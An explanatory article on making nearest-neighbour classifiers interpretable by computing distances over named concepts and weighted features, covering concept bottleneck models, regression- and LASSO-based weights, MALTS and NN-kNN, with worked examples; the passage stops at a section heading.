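# Nearest-Neighbour Classification with Similarity Built from Named Concepts and Weighted Features

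## What is compared when a classifier says two cases are alike?

A nearest-neighbour classifier is a program that labels a new case by finding the stored cases most like it and giving it the label that most of them have. A clinic could use one to sort patients by risk, or a naturalist to identify the bird in a photograph. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace the method to work by Fix and Hodges in 1951 and by Cover and Hart in 1967. Much of its appeal is that its labels can be explained with examples. A doctor who doubts a label can look up the records of the earlier patients it was based on.

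The examples show which cases the program treated as near, but not why those cases were nearer than others. When the distance is computed from recorded facts such as age or blood pressure, anyone can work out the reason. Current image and text systems mostly measure distance between embeddings, which are vectors of learned network activations whose individual coordinates have no assigned meaning. One line of research keeps the neighbours and tries to make the distance understandable again by computing it from inputs that have names. These may be weighted features, attributes that annotators marked by hand, answers to yes/no questions, or concepts that a neural network predicts. A concept here is a named property that a person can check in a case, such as "curved beak".

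### From stored cases to a vote

*k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) divides nearest-neighbour classification into two stages, finding the neighbours and then using them to determine the class. In practice, it helps to divide it a little further.

A k-nearest-neighbours (k-NN) program stores every training case with its label. The basic version learns nothing else, so textbooks call the method "lazy learning". Each case is a list of numbers, one per feature, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 so that a salary in the thousands does not outweigh an age in years. When a new case (the query) arrives, the program measures its distance to every stored case and predicts its label by a vote among the k closest.

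The simplest voting rule is a majority vote among the k nearest neighbours. Cunningham and Delany also describe weighting each neighbour's vote by the inverse of its distance, which can change the result. Suppose k is 3, with one neighbour of class X at distance 0.1 and two of class O at distance 0.4. A majority vote returns O. With inverse-distance weights, X scores 10 and O scores 5, so the result is X.

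This kind of classification can still be followed at a much larger scale. Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, built a k-NN classifier over ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs. They ran each training photograph through DINOv2, a pretrained image network, and stored the resulting embedding with its label. For a query photograph, the program retrieves the embeddings at the smallest cosine distance (a measure based on the angle between two vectors) and weights their votes by rank, so that closer neighbours count more. In one example, the five nearest photographs all looked reasonable but carried four different labels, and the closest two had contributed to wrong answers when the team tested the memory on its own training images. Reducing the votes of neighbours that had contributed to such errors changed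 the prediction to the correct class. The team also examined some odd-looking mistakes, such as predicting a type of fence for a photograph officially labelled as a teddy bear. The neighbours made many of these predictions look sensible, which suggested that the official labels might be wrong.

The list shows which five photographs' votes decided the label. This is an advantage over an ordinary neural network, where nobody can point to the training images behind a decision. But the list doesn't show why those five, out of more than a million, were nearest.

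The cosine distance between two embeddings is hard to interpret because the individual coordinates have no particular meaning. The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, and a program could print every term, but the printout would not help. Rudin and colleagues explain that a standard network may scatter information about one concept across many coordinates, while a single coordinate may respond to several unrelated concepts. They give the example of a neuron that fires strongly for both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. If two photographs agree on that coordinate, a reader learns very little about what they have in common.

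Which images count as alike also depends on the network. Geirhos and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of photographs containing several objects, first with DINOv2 and then with CLIP, which is trained on images paired with text. DINOv2 mostly returned images of one of the objects, whereas CLIP often returned images that blended them. The comparison is qualitative and uses hand-picked photographs, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. But it shows that two systems with identical voting rules can measure similarity differently, with no setting that a person could inspect to find the difference.

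Researchers have tried to explain embedding distances after the fact. In *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026) train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary. They then remove one direction at a time from either image of a pair and record how far the similarity score falls. From 1,500 such changes per pair, a linear regression recovered the original scores with a mean R² above 0.87 (1 is perfect). This is useful for auditing an existing system, but the regression only approximates the score, and the directions have no names. A person looks at the image crops that activate a direction most and decides what it stands for.

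The demand applies to text as well as images. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, notes that a search system in a sensitive domain may have to justify, possibly in a legal setting, why it picked certain documents as most similar.

### A distance with a name on every term

The alternative is to compute the distance over named quantities from the start. Write x for the query and z for a stored case, and let j run over the features. The general readable form is

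$$d(x,z)=\sum_j w_j\,|x_j-z_j|$$

where x_j and z_j are the two cases' values on feature j, and the feature weight w_j is the number that multiplies their difference. Cunningham and Delany give essentially this formula as the basic k-NN distance. For a feature without a numerical scale, such as blood group, the difference is 0 if the two values match and 1 if they do not.

The distance between two cases is a sum of terms, one for each feature, and no term can be negative, so each term is exactly that feature's share of the distance. If the term for age is 0.2 and the total is 0.5, age accounts for 40% of the distance. These shares don't have to be estimated afterwards, because the program ranks cases by adding up the same terms.

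Suppose a query bird and two stored birds, A and B, are each scored from 0 to 1 on three properties, all with weight 1.

| | Curved beak | Dark wing | Crest | Distance to query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 + 0 + 0 = 0.3 |

B is nearer. The whole of B's distance comes from the beak and the whole of A's comes from the wing, while the crest separates nobody. Someone who knows birds can now object to something specific. Perhaps wings look darker in shade and ought to count for half as much. With a weight of 0.5 on the wing, A's distance drops to 0.2 and A becomes the nearest neighbour, and if A and B belong to different species the predicted label changes too. (Weights usually come from training and not from somebody's hunch.)

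Naming the features does not settle which distance formula to use, and the choice can change which case is nearest. Cunningham and Delany compare three points, A = (1,1), B = (5,1) and C = (4,4), under a family of distances that raise each difference to a power p, add the results and take the p-th root. B is always at distance 4 from A because the two differ on only one feature. C is at distance 6 when p is 1, 4.24 when p is 2 (the ordinary straight-line distance) and 3.78 when p is 3, which makes it nearer to A than B is. A larger p gives more weight to the features on which two cases differ most. The plain sum, p = 1, is called Manhattan or L1 distance, and it has the practical advantage that a difference of 0.2 adds the same amount to the distance wherever it occurs.

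Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, choose the L1 distance partly for that reason, reading each term as the mismatch due to one concept. They compare an image's predicted concept scores with a list of the concepts the class should show. In their worked example, the distance over eight concepts is 1.4. A concept that the class should lack but the network scored at 0.5 contributes 0.5, and one that should be present but scored only 0.7 contributes 0.3, so a person reviewing the decision would know which concept to check first.

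Weighting features is related to using embeddings because, as Rudin and colleagues point out, learning a distance for k-NN is mathematically the same as running k-NN with a fixed distance in a learned space. Learning feature weights is a very restricted way to learn that space. It can stretch or shrink each axis but cannot mix axes, so each one keeps its name. A deep network mixes them freely, which is much of the reason embeddings work so well on photographs, but the resulting axes no longer have names.

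A distance built from named features can still be hard to interpret. Cunningham and Delany warn that k-NN is very sensitive to irrelevant or redundant features, because every feature contributes to the sum. The effect is easy to spot with three features, but with three hundred, a reader has to look through a long list of small numbers. Many differences that no expert would care about may then add up and put two cases far apart.

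### Where the names come from

Some datasets have named features, such as age, sex and number of past strokes in a hospital table. Rudin and colleagues describe such features as individually meaningful, unlike the single pixels of an image. A k-NN classifier can run directly on the table without a neural network, and people can inspect both the distance and the values used to compute it.

For photographs, someone has to supply the values, and the most direct way is to ask people. The best-known example is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which Caltech lists as having 11,788 images of 200 species, each with 312 binary attributes for features such as wing colour and beak shape. A single online worker annotated each image, according to *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026), and most research on concept models uses a reduced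 version with 112 attributes.

A nearest-neighbour method needs attribute values for the query as well as for the stored cases, so a system that relied only on hand annotation would need a person to annotate every new photograph before classifying it. The third source of named coordinates, a concept extractor, avoids this by using a model to turn a raw image or text into concept scores. A case's concept vector is the list of its scores, one per concept.

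Most work on concept extractors developed around the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which predicts concepts first and then predicts the label from those concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) writes it as f(g(x)), where g maps the input x to concept scores and f maps the scores to a label, so the input can affect the label only through the scores. For knee x-rays, g might score bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space, and f would turn those scores into a grade of arthritis. The paper compares three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, f learns from the annotators' concept labels and g learns separately to predict those labels, so f receives predicted scores only when the model is in use. Sequential training fits g first and then trains f on g's predictions, including the mistakes. Joint training fits both at once, minimising the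 error on the label plus λ times the error on the concepts. A large λ approaches sequential training, and as λ falls towards zero the model approaches an ordinary network whose scores need not match the concepts. Joint training therefore leaves the most room for the scores to carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, which researchers call leakage.

A nearest-neighbour version replaces f with a distance and a vote. That part may need little or no training, but there is still a similar choice about which concept vectors to store for the training images. The program can store the annotators' vectors, which are clean but differ in character from the extractor's output for a query. Or it can store the extractor's own predictions, which tend to contain the same kinds of errors as its output for the query.

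Concept scores can also be soft or hard. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives the usual definitions, in which a soft CBM passes concept probabilities to the label predictor and a hard CBM passes only binary values. With hard scores, an equally weighted L1 distance is the number of concepts on which two cases disagree, which is easier to read but coarser. Two images scored 0.49 and 0.51 on "curved beak" are 0.02 apart on that concept with soft scores and 1 apart after rounding. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, rounding 0.5 up shrinks the distance from 1.4 to 1. The one borderline concept then accounts for all of the distance, and the smaller doubts about the other concepts are lost. Soft scores are more common, which *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) attributes to their better performance. Koh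 and colleagues' sequential and joint models instead feed f the raw scores (logits) from before the conversion to probabilities. Logits have no upper or lower limit, so one extreme concept could outweigh all the rest in a distance.

It also matters who wrote the list of concepts. A list is human-defined if people chose the entries, as with the clinical signs that radiologists use to grade a knee. It is only human-readable if a model produced it and people can understand the entries. Many recent systems use human-readable lists because annotation is expensive. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a large language model proposes concepts for each class. Filters then discard entries that are longer than 30 characters, nearly duplicate one another, or are too similar to a class name. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the language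 model proposed about 26 concepts per class, and about 17 remained after filtering.

*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) instead uses a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a trained network, and names them afterwards. It trains a new layer to predict the named concepts rather than using the autoencoder's output directly as the bottleneck, on the grounds that guesses about what such features mean are often difficult to validate. The names are readable, but they began as a person's or a model's interpretation of the network's internals, and were not chosen for being things an expert would look for.

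*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), on recognising hate speech and counter speech, compares a list of concepts curated by experts with one that a language model generated over several rounds of prompting. The concepts are adjectives that may or may not describe a text. Only 23.8% of the experts' adjectives had a match in the generated list, yet models trained on the generated list scored just 0.3% and 1.9% lower on two datasets by macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts every class equally. The paper takes this as a sign of robustness, which is fair for classification. The result is less reassuring for someone who wants to know why two texts count as alike, because most of the experts' vocabulary could disappear from the explanation with little change in accuracy.

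## How are features weighted, and what do the weights mean?

Changing the weights can change which stored example is nearest, as the two birds from the earlier example show. With every weight at 1, bird B was at distance 0.3 from the query and A was at 0.4. If the beak counts double, the weights for beak, wing and crest are (2, 1, 1). A stays at 0.4 because it differs from the query only on the wing, while B differs only on the beak, so its distance doubles to 0.6. A is now the nearest neighbour, and with k = 1 the query gets A's species.

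This ordering depends only on the ratio of the beak's weight to the wing's. A ranks ahead of B whenever that ratio is more than 4/3, and multiplying every weight by ten would change all the distances but not their order. The crest's weight has no effect, even at 100, because all three birds have the same crest. A feature's influence therefore depends on both its weight and how much the cases differ on that feature.

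The methods in this section mostly work on recorded features, so they need no concept extractor.

### One set of weights, many sets, or a matrix

A global weighting uses the same weights for every comparison, while a local weighting lets them vary, usually by giving each stored case its own set. Local weighting dates back at least to work by Ricci and Avesani in 1995, and it suits data in which a feature matters in one region but not in another. For example, blood pressure might separate outcomes well among older patients but poorly among younger ones.

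Local weights make distances harder to compare. If bird A had its own wing weight of 0.5 and B kept a weight of 1 on everything, A would be at a distance of 0.2 and B at 0.3. A would then be nearer partly because its wing difference counted half as much. Someone checking the result would need to see both sets of weights.

Global and local weightings both treat features one at a time. A Mahalanobis distance in its general form also multiplies the differences on pairs of features together:

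$$d(x,z)^2=\sum_j\sum_k M_{jk}\,(x_j-z_j)(x_k-z_k)$$

If the matrix M is diagonal, meaning that M_jk is zero whenever j and k differ, the squared distance is a sum of squared feature differences, each with its own weight. A full matrix also weights the products of differences on pairs of features. Suppose two birds differ by 0.3 on the beak and 0.4 on the wing, in the same direction, and the matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. The squared distance is 0.09 for the beak, 0.16 for the wing and 0.12 for the two together, or 0.37 in all. The 0.12 depends on both differences, so it can't be assigned to the beak or the wing alone. If the wing difference ran the other way, this joint term would be −0.12 and the total would fall to 0.13.

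The classical Mahalanobis distance sets M to the inverse covariance matrix of the features, so it ignores the labels. Later methods learn M from data. Two of the best known, Neighbourhood Components Analysis (2004) and Large Margin Nearest Neighbour (2009), learn a linear transformation of the feature space that improves k-NN accuracy. In its experiments, *MALTS* (Parikh, Rudin and Volfovsky, 2020) uses a diagonal M, which only stretches or compresses each feature, because a full matrix is harder to interpret.

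### Weights from people

The simplest way to set weights is to ask an expert on the subject. This works for three bird features. With forty, the expert would have to judge how a small difference in each feature trades off against small differences in all the others, and Parikh and colleagues doubt that people are good at this. They make a similar complaint about coarsened exact matching, where the user divides each feature's values into bins and treats cases as equal if they fall in the same bin for every feature. To choose the bins well, the user must already know which differences leave the outcome unchanged, and finding that out is much of the purpose of the analysis.

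Experts may find it easier to say which cases belong together than to set feature weights. Zhang, Shi and Huang (2024), in *Semisupervised Score Based Matching Algorithm*, start from pairs of US counties that specialists judged comparable for a study of how in-person schooling affected the spread of Covid-19. Their algorithm chooses weights that make the score difference small within the experts' pairs and large between counties they did not pair. It then adds the pairs with the highest confidence to the training set and fits the weights again. Early mistakes could build up, so the method also removes doubtful pairs.

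The authors call the learned weights a measure of variable importance, but they enter the score differently from the weights in the bird example. The score is the square of a single weighted sum:

$$S(x,z)=\Big(\sum_j \beta_j\,(x_j-z_j)\Big)^2$$

Differences can therefore cancel. Suppose a third bird, C, has beak 0.7, wing 0.9 and the same crest as the query. It differs from the query by 0.2 on the beak and 0.4 on the wing. With weights of 2 for the beak and −1 for the wing, the sum is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, so C counts as identical to the query although two of its three features differ. With the weighted L1 distance and weights (2, 1, 1), C is at 0.8, further away than A or B. Both formulas give each named feature one weight, but only the L1 distance can be divided into a contribution from each feature.

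### Weights from a logistic regression

Medical researchers often have a regression model before they have a nearest-neighbour system, and the regression already estimates which factors matter. In *K-Nearest Neighbor Algorithm Coupled with Logistic Regression in Medical Case-Based Reasoning Systems*, Campillo-Gimenez, Jouini and colleagues (2013) combined the two methods to predict which dialysis patients in Brittany would join the kidney transplant waiting list within a year. They had complete records for 1,137 patients, of whom 255 had joined the list. Each record had 19 yes/no attributes, including age group, diabetes, heart disease and whether the clinic was public or private.

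They split the patients at random into three groups of 379. On the first group they fitted a logistic regression, which gives each attribute a coefficient and a standard error. Dividing the squared coefficient by the squared standard error gives the Wald statistic, and an attribute's weight is its share of the total:

$$w_a=\frac{\hat\beta_a^2/\hat\sigma_a^2}{\sum_{b}\hat\beta_b^2/\hat\sigma_b^2}$$

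The team used the second group to choose k and the third to test the result. The distance between two patients is the sum of the weights of the attributes on which they differ. The paper swaps its formulas for distance and similarity, evidently by mistake. The team also weighted the stored patients, giving a smaller vote to those whose outcomes the regression predicted badly, on the reasoning that such patients are poor guides to others.

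Age received 65.4% of the weight. The next largest weights were 6.1% for a past malignancy and 5.7% for ischaemic heart disease. Two patients who differ only in age group would therefore be much further apart than two who differ on all 18 other attributes. The weighting did not help with these 19 attributes, and plain logistic regression and plain k-NN tended to do better than the combined methods.

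The team then added 50 random attributes unrelated to the waiting list. Plain k-NN and plain regression became noticeably worse. The version that weighted both attributes and patients stayed at around 88% on AUC, the probability that a method ranks a random registered patient above a random unregistered one. The test used one random split of one region's patients, so it is modest evidence that the combination can withstand irrelevant data.

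The weights fared much worse, with the random attributes together taking 63.1% of the total and age falling to 12.2%. This happened because a coefficient with no real effect still has a Wald statistic of about 1 on average, so fifty of them add roughly 50 to the total. Even after a standard stepwise procedure removed weak attributes, 48.9% of the weight was still on noise. A doctor would have seen a prediction about as good as before, but the reasons listed for it would have been mainly attributes that the researchers had made up.

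A Wald weight grows with both the size of an effect and the precision of its estimate. A rare condition that strongly affects the outcome may get a small weight because few patients in the training data have it.

### Learning to stretch the features

A more direct approach is to choose the weights that make nearest neighbours predict well. Parikh and colleagues do this in MALTS (Matching After Learning to Stretch), a method for estimating the effects of treatments. To estimate how a job programme affected a participant's income, for example, a researcher finds similar people who did not take part and compares their earnings with the participant's. This is nearest-neighbour prediction of an amount of money instead of a label. Parikh and colleagues want to make k-NN less sensitive to irrelevant features, a weakness that earlier work nicknamed the toenail problem after one such feature, toenail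 length.

MALTS sets aside part of the data for learning the weights. For each person i in that part, it predicts the outcome as an average over the other people l in the same treatment group, in which nearer people count more:

$$\hat y_i=\frac{\sum_{l} e^{-d(x_i,x_l)}\,y_l}{\sum_{l} e^{-d(x_i,x_l)}}$$

The program then adjusts the stretches to reduce the total absolute error of these predictions plus a penalty on large stretches. A feature's stretch grows if stretching it brings people with similar outcomes together, and shrinks towards zero if the feature is useless. Next, the program uses the finished distance to find neighbours in the rest of the data, and repeats the procedure over five different splits. Because the two parts of the data are separate, it never uses a person's own outcome to choose that person's neighbours.

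In simulations with 2,500 people, 15 relevant continuous features and 25 irrelevant ones, MALTS estimated individual effects better than the other matching methods. It did about as well as causal forests and BART, two flexible methods that build many decision trees. Results were similar with yes/no features and with a mix of both types.

They also tried MALTS on a standard benchmark from a real employment programme. Because the programme assigned places at random, its average effect on 1978 earnings is known to be $886. MALTS estimated $882 on the randomised data. In a harder version, the comparison group came from a separate survey of male household heads, who differed a lot from the participants. MALTS gave $608, which is 31% too low, and reached $892 only after they excluded people whose neighbours were too far away. Causal forest gave −$180 and BART gave $713. The $892 is impressive,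 but they chose the distance cut-off by rule of thumb from a plot, on data whose answer was public.

In the same example, the readable distance lets an analyst see at once that one man's matches are no basis for an estimate. He was 42, had no degree and had earned $44,758 in 1975, but the program's matches for him included a 25-year-old with eight years of schooling. The authors suggest that the man's "degree" field may contain a data error.

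### Weights borrowed from a predictive model

MALTS needs a lot of computation because every change to a stretch changes many distances. Lanners, Parikh and colleagues (2023), in *Variable Importance Matching for Causal Inference*, reduce the computation by training any model that predicts the outcome and weighting each feature by its importance to that model. The weight of feature j is M_jj = |θ_j|, where θ_j is its importance.

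Their main version uses LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. They fit one LASSO to the treated people and one to the untreated, divide each set of absolute coefficients by its sum, and average the two sets to get the weights for an L1 distance. Classification has no treatment groups, so the procedure would reduce to fitting a model of the label and using its coefficients as weights.

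For a linear model with coefficients β_j, these weights have an exact meaning before the rescaling. If f is the model's prediction, then

$$|f(x)-f(z)|=\Big|\sum_j\beta_j(x_j-z_j)\Big|\le\sum_j|\beta_j|\,|x_j-z_j|=d(x,z)$$

If two cases are at distance 0.2, their expected outcomes differ by at most 0.2. Lanners and colleagues also prove that, among weightings with the same total, this weighting gives the smallest worst-case gap in expected outcome at any given distance.

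Two cases with the same prediction can still be far apart. If f is twice the beak score minus the wing score, the query and bird C both get 0.5, yet they are 0.8 apart. Prognostic score matching, which matches on the prediction alone, would treat them as equivalent. The paper compares this method with LASSO-based distances on a partly simulated dataset of 10,000 students in 76 schools, where the true average effect was 0.24. The LASSO distance estimated 0.249, and two prognostic methods estimated 0.251 and 0.260. All three are close, but only the LASSO distance found neighbours who were similar in prior achievement and in their school's average attitude to learning. Somebody checking the neighbours by eye would probably accept the LASSO neighbours and question the others.

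The LASSO shortcut was also several orders of magnitude faster than MALTS, which ran out of memory (16 GB) on the largest datasets. As the number of useless features grew alongside eight important ones, the LASSO version stayed accurate while MALTS got worse. Nonlinear outcomes were less of a problem than one might expect, because the linear model only sets the weights and the estimate comes from the neighbours.

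However, LASSO can miss a feature completely. In the paper's simulation, the outcome was the square of one feature whose values were symmetric around zero. High and low values both raise the outcome, so the best straight line is flat and the coefficient is close to zero. A shallow decision tree found the feature and gave better estimates. Even with the right weight, a plain difference is a poor measure of similarity for this feature, because it puts −1 and 1 far apart although their outcomes are the same.

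### One dataset, two distances

All the data-driven weights so far depend on what the model was trained to predict. In *Double Variable Importance Matching to Estimate Distinct Causal Effects*, Li, Lanners and Engelhard (2026) make this explicit with medical data, where it matters both whether a patient relapses within some period and, if so, how soon. A treatment can improve one of these outcomes and worsen the other.

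Their method fits a two-part model that uses the same features in both parts. A logistic regression predicts the probability that the event does not happen within the period, and a second regression predicts the logarithm of the time to the event. The absolute values of each regression's coefficients become the weights of a separate distance, so every patient has two sets of nearest neighbours.

Tests on simulated data covered four settings, with 20,000 patients in each dataset and 300 repetitions. A single distance that averaged the two sets of weights did worse than the separate weights on both questions in all four settings. It added 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points of average error for event probability, and the loss was larger for timing in most settings. Where the same features changed the treatment's effect on both outcomes, the timing error rose from 38.5 to 45.9 in the simulation's time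 units, while an unweighted distance gave 55.6. The simulated patients came from the same kind of model that the method fits, which helps the method. A Cox model, the standard regression for survival times, had a lower error on event probability than the method (5.2 against 7.9) when treatment effects varied only for that outcome.

The team then applied the method to 1,157 leukaemia patients who had received stem-cell transplants from one of two kinds of donor. It estimated that one kind raised the ten-year rate of leukaemia-free survival by about five percentage points on average compared with the other. The true effects are unknown, so the result illustrates the method but does not confirm it.

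Whether two patients are similar therefore depends on the purpose of the comparison. Two patients may be close in their risk of relapse but far apart in how soon they would relapse, and both distances can be correct. A general-purpose distance over named features also involves a choice about how much each feature matters, even if every weight is 1.

### Training the weights and the votes together

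Regression and MALTS set the weights before an ordinary neighbour search uses them. NN-kNN, a system first published in 2024, rebuilds k-NN as a neural network so that training can adjust the feature weights and the votes at the same time. *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (Ye, Leake and colleagues, 2025) revises it to handle larger datasets.

The revised network measures the weighted distance from the query to a sample of stored cases from each class. Each stored case has a radius, and its activation depends on how the distance compares with that radius. If a case still has the starting radius B, its activation is about 0.98 at distance zero, 0.5 at half the radius and 0.02 at the full radius. The network multiplies each activation by a weight for that case, adds the result to the total for the case's class, and predicts the class with the largest total.

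This replaces the fixed number k. Ordinary k-NN returns k neighbours even when the query is unlike any stored case. In NN-kNN, such a query activates hardly any cases, so a person can see that the prediction has little support.

The 2024 version had either one global weighting or a separate weighting for each stored case. Separate weightings tended to be more accurate, but they required many parameters and could overfit. The revision offers a compromise called "glocal" weighting, in which the network learns a few shared weightings, say four, and four coefficients per stored case that mix them. For images of digits with 64 features, each stored image then needs four numbers of its own instead of 64. The formula as printed keeps the shared weights from going far below zero but does not limit the coefficients, so a trained model is worth checking for negative weights. A negative weight would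 make a case count as nearer the more it differed from the query on that feature.

The authors tested the model on small public datasets and on two artificial ones called Zebra, in which the classes alternate in stripes. In Zebra (a), only the first of two features matters. In Zebra (b), the first matters in one region and the second in the rest, so no single set of weights can be right everywhere. The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the starting radius set from the fifth-nearest neighbour.

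| Dataset | One shared weighting | Four shared weightings | 2024 version, best setting | Ordinary neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 98.0 | 97.3 | 96.6 | 98.7 |
| Zebra (a) | 80.0 | 98.2 | 91.8 | 78.2 |
| Zebra (b) | 71.8 | 93.2 | 96.8 | 67.3 |
| Wine | 83.8 | 84.3 | 99.4 | 83.6 |
| Breast cancer | 98.6 | 98.4 | 95.9 | 95.1 |
| Balance | 94.2 | 95.2 | 94.4 | 99.4 |
| Digits | 98.3 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 98.3 |

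All of these figures are probably too high. Ye and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on the test data stopped improving, and tried different settings until they found the best. They say that a separate validation set would have been more robust but that the smaller datasets had too few cases for one. Some results also depend heavily on the settings. Wine reaches 97.2% with four weightings if the radius comes from the single nearest neighbour.

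Extra weightings helped greatly on the Zebra data, which the authors designed to be hard for a single weighting. On Iris, breast cancer, balance and digits, moving from one weighting to four changed accuracy by one point or less. This small difference is useful for explanation, because one list of weights is much easier to read than a different list for every stored case.

### Reading a weight

If a program gives education a weight of 1.8 and age a weight of 0.8, there are several reasons to be careful about concluding that education matters more than twice as much.

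First, a weight depends on the units of its feature. If a regression gives age a coefficient of 0.02 per year, it gives 0.2 per decade. A ten-year gap contributes 0.2 to the distance either way, but the printed weight is ten times larger in the second case. With LASSO, the choice of units can even change which features are kept, because the penalty depends on the size of the coefficient. Rescaling the features first removes the units, but the weights then depend on the rescaling method. If every feature is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one enormous salary squeezes everyone else's into a narrow band. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies differences in rare yes/no features. When 2% of patients have a condition, its standard deviation is 0.14, so patients with and without it differ by about seven standard deviations.

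The effect of a weight also depends on the distance formula. In the LASSO method, doubling a weight doubles that feature's contribution to the distance. In Li and colleagues' method, it doubles the contribution to the squared distance. MALTS multiplies each feature by its stretch before squaring, so doubling a stretch quadruples the contribution to the squared distance. The 1.8 and 0.8 above are rounded averages of the stretches that MALTS learned in the employment study. For equal differences, education therefore counts about five times as much as age in the squared distance.

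Those stretches were also unstable. Over 100 estimations, each stretch had a standard deviation of about half its average. The averages for being Black, Hispanic, married or without a degree were between 1.11 and 1.25, with standard deviations near 0.6, so their order means very little. Some of this variation may come from all the stretches growing or shrinking together, which would matter less.

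Correlated features can also get misleading weights. Suppose two columns, u and v, are identical in the training data, and the outcome is 2u. Coefficients of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all fit perfectly and have the same LASSO penalty, so LASSO has no basis for choosing among them. When the columns are nearly identical, small chance differences in the data tend to determine which one LASSO keeps. The other gets a weight of zero, so a zero weight does not show that a feature is irrelevant. If a new patient matches a stored case on u but differs by 0.4 on v, the distance on these two features is 0 with coefficients of 2 and 0, but 0.4 with coefficients of 1 and 1. With logistic regression and Wald weights, correlation inflates the standard errors of both coefficients, so two features that matter a great deal together may each get a small weight.

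Even when every weight is sound, the final label cannot be divided among the features as neatly as each distance can. With weights of (2, 1, 1), all of A's distance comes from the wing, but the wing counts against A because it is the only feature on which A matches poorly. A is chosen because B's beak is a worse match. With two candidates and k = 1, the comparison can still be divided by feature. B is 0.2 further away than A because the beak contributes 0.6 in A's favour and the wing contributes 0.4 against it.

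Feature shares no longer add up once several neighbours vote. Under majority voting, a small change in one feature usually does nothing, but occasionally it swaps one neighbour for another and changes the label. The effect then depends on which cases lie just outside the first k. Weighting the votes by distance makes the change smoother, but the shares still do not add up. Take a neighbour at distance 0.4, with 0.2 from the beak and 0.2 from the wing. Its inverse-distance vote is 2.5. Removing either term would raise the vote to 5, and removing both would make the distance zero and the vote infinite. No division of the 2.5 between beak and wing accounts for all of these changes. An accurate explanation can give exact shares for each distance, but it has to show the vote as a list of neighbours.

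### When a network supplies the features

The Zebra and Iris tests used recorded numbers. For photographs and text, the revised NN-kNN first passes the input through a feature extractor, such as ResNet for images or doc2vec for documents, which is either pretrained or trained with the rest of the model. Earlier work also combined neural networks with stored examples. In a 2018 model by Oscar Li and colleagues, a network classifies an input by comparing it with learned prototypes held in one of its layers. A 2019 survey by Keane and Kenny covers "twin systems", which pair a network with a case-based reasoner that uses examples to explain the network's outputs afterwards.

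With an extractor in place, a person can still see which stored cases NN-kNN activated, how strongly, and how their votes added up. But the feature weights lose most of their meaning, because they now apply to the coordinates of an embedding. The data do not fix even the size of a weight, since doubling a coordinate's values and halving its weight would leave every distance and prediction unchanged. Age in years does not have this problem, because its scale is set outside the model.

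Parikh and colleagues planned a similar extension of MALTS to medical records, images and text. They also conjectured that stretching the original features should be enough for most datasets, since deep networks mainly improve on other methods where the data have no natural representation, as in vision and speech. Photographs have no such representation, so a distance with meaningful weights needs a concept extractor whose scores have a fixed scale.

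## How can images be classified by distance between predicted concepts?

Computer vision researchers were already predicting named properties from photographs in 2009. Some did this to recognise classes for which they had no training photographs, rather than for explanation.

### Describing a class instead of photographing it

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, introduced attribute-based classification. A person describes each class by properties such as shape, colour or geography. The program learns to recognise those properties from other images, which can come from unrelated datasets, and then detects a new class from its description. The descriptions of animals came from an existing table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with different animals.

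Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, used named properties to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained one yes/no classifier for each describable trait, such as gender, race or age. A second set of classifiers, which did not need hand-labelled traits, scored how much a face, or a region of it, resembles a particular reference person. Such a score has a name, but it means little to someone who has never seen the reference person.

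*Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, by Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues from the same year, makes the nearest-neighbour step explicit. Its example describes each animal by the answers to five yes-or-no questions: is it furry, does it have a tail, can it breathe underwater, is it carnivorous, and is it slow moving? A dog is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). The program predicts the answers for a new input and returns the class whose answers are nearest to the predicted ones.

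The team tested this on brain scans. Nine people looked at 60 words, each with a small drawing, and thought about the object while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Online workers described each word by answering 218 questions, such as "is it manmade?" and "can you hold it?", on a scale from 1 to 5. The team fitted a linear regression to predict the answers from the scans for 58 of the words. The program then predicted answers from the scans for the other two words and matched each scan to the word whose answers were nearer. It was right 80.9% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing, although choosing between two words is a fairly easy test. When the team replaced this readable description with how often each word occurs alongside 5,000 common words, accuracy fell to 69.7%, and it was lower for every participant.

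Palatucci and colleagues also worked out how many wrong answers such a system can tolerate, which depends on the class. If a class is far from all the others, the system can get several answers wrong and still choose correctly, but if the class has a close neighbour, even one wrong answer may be too many. Two classes can even share the same list of answers. A wolf would also be (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) on the five questions above, so the system could not tell it from a dog even if it predicted every answer correctly.

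### One prototype per class

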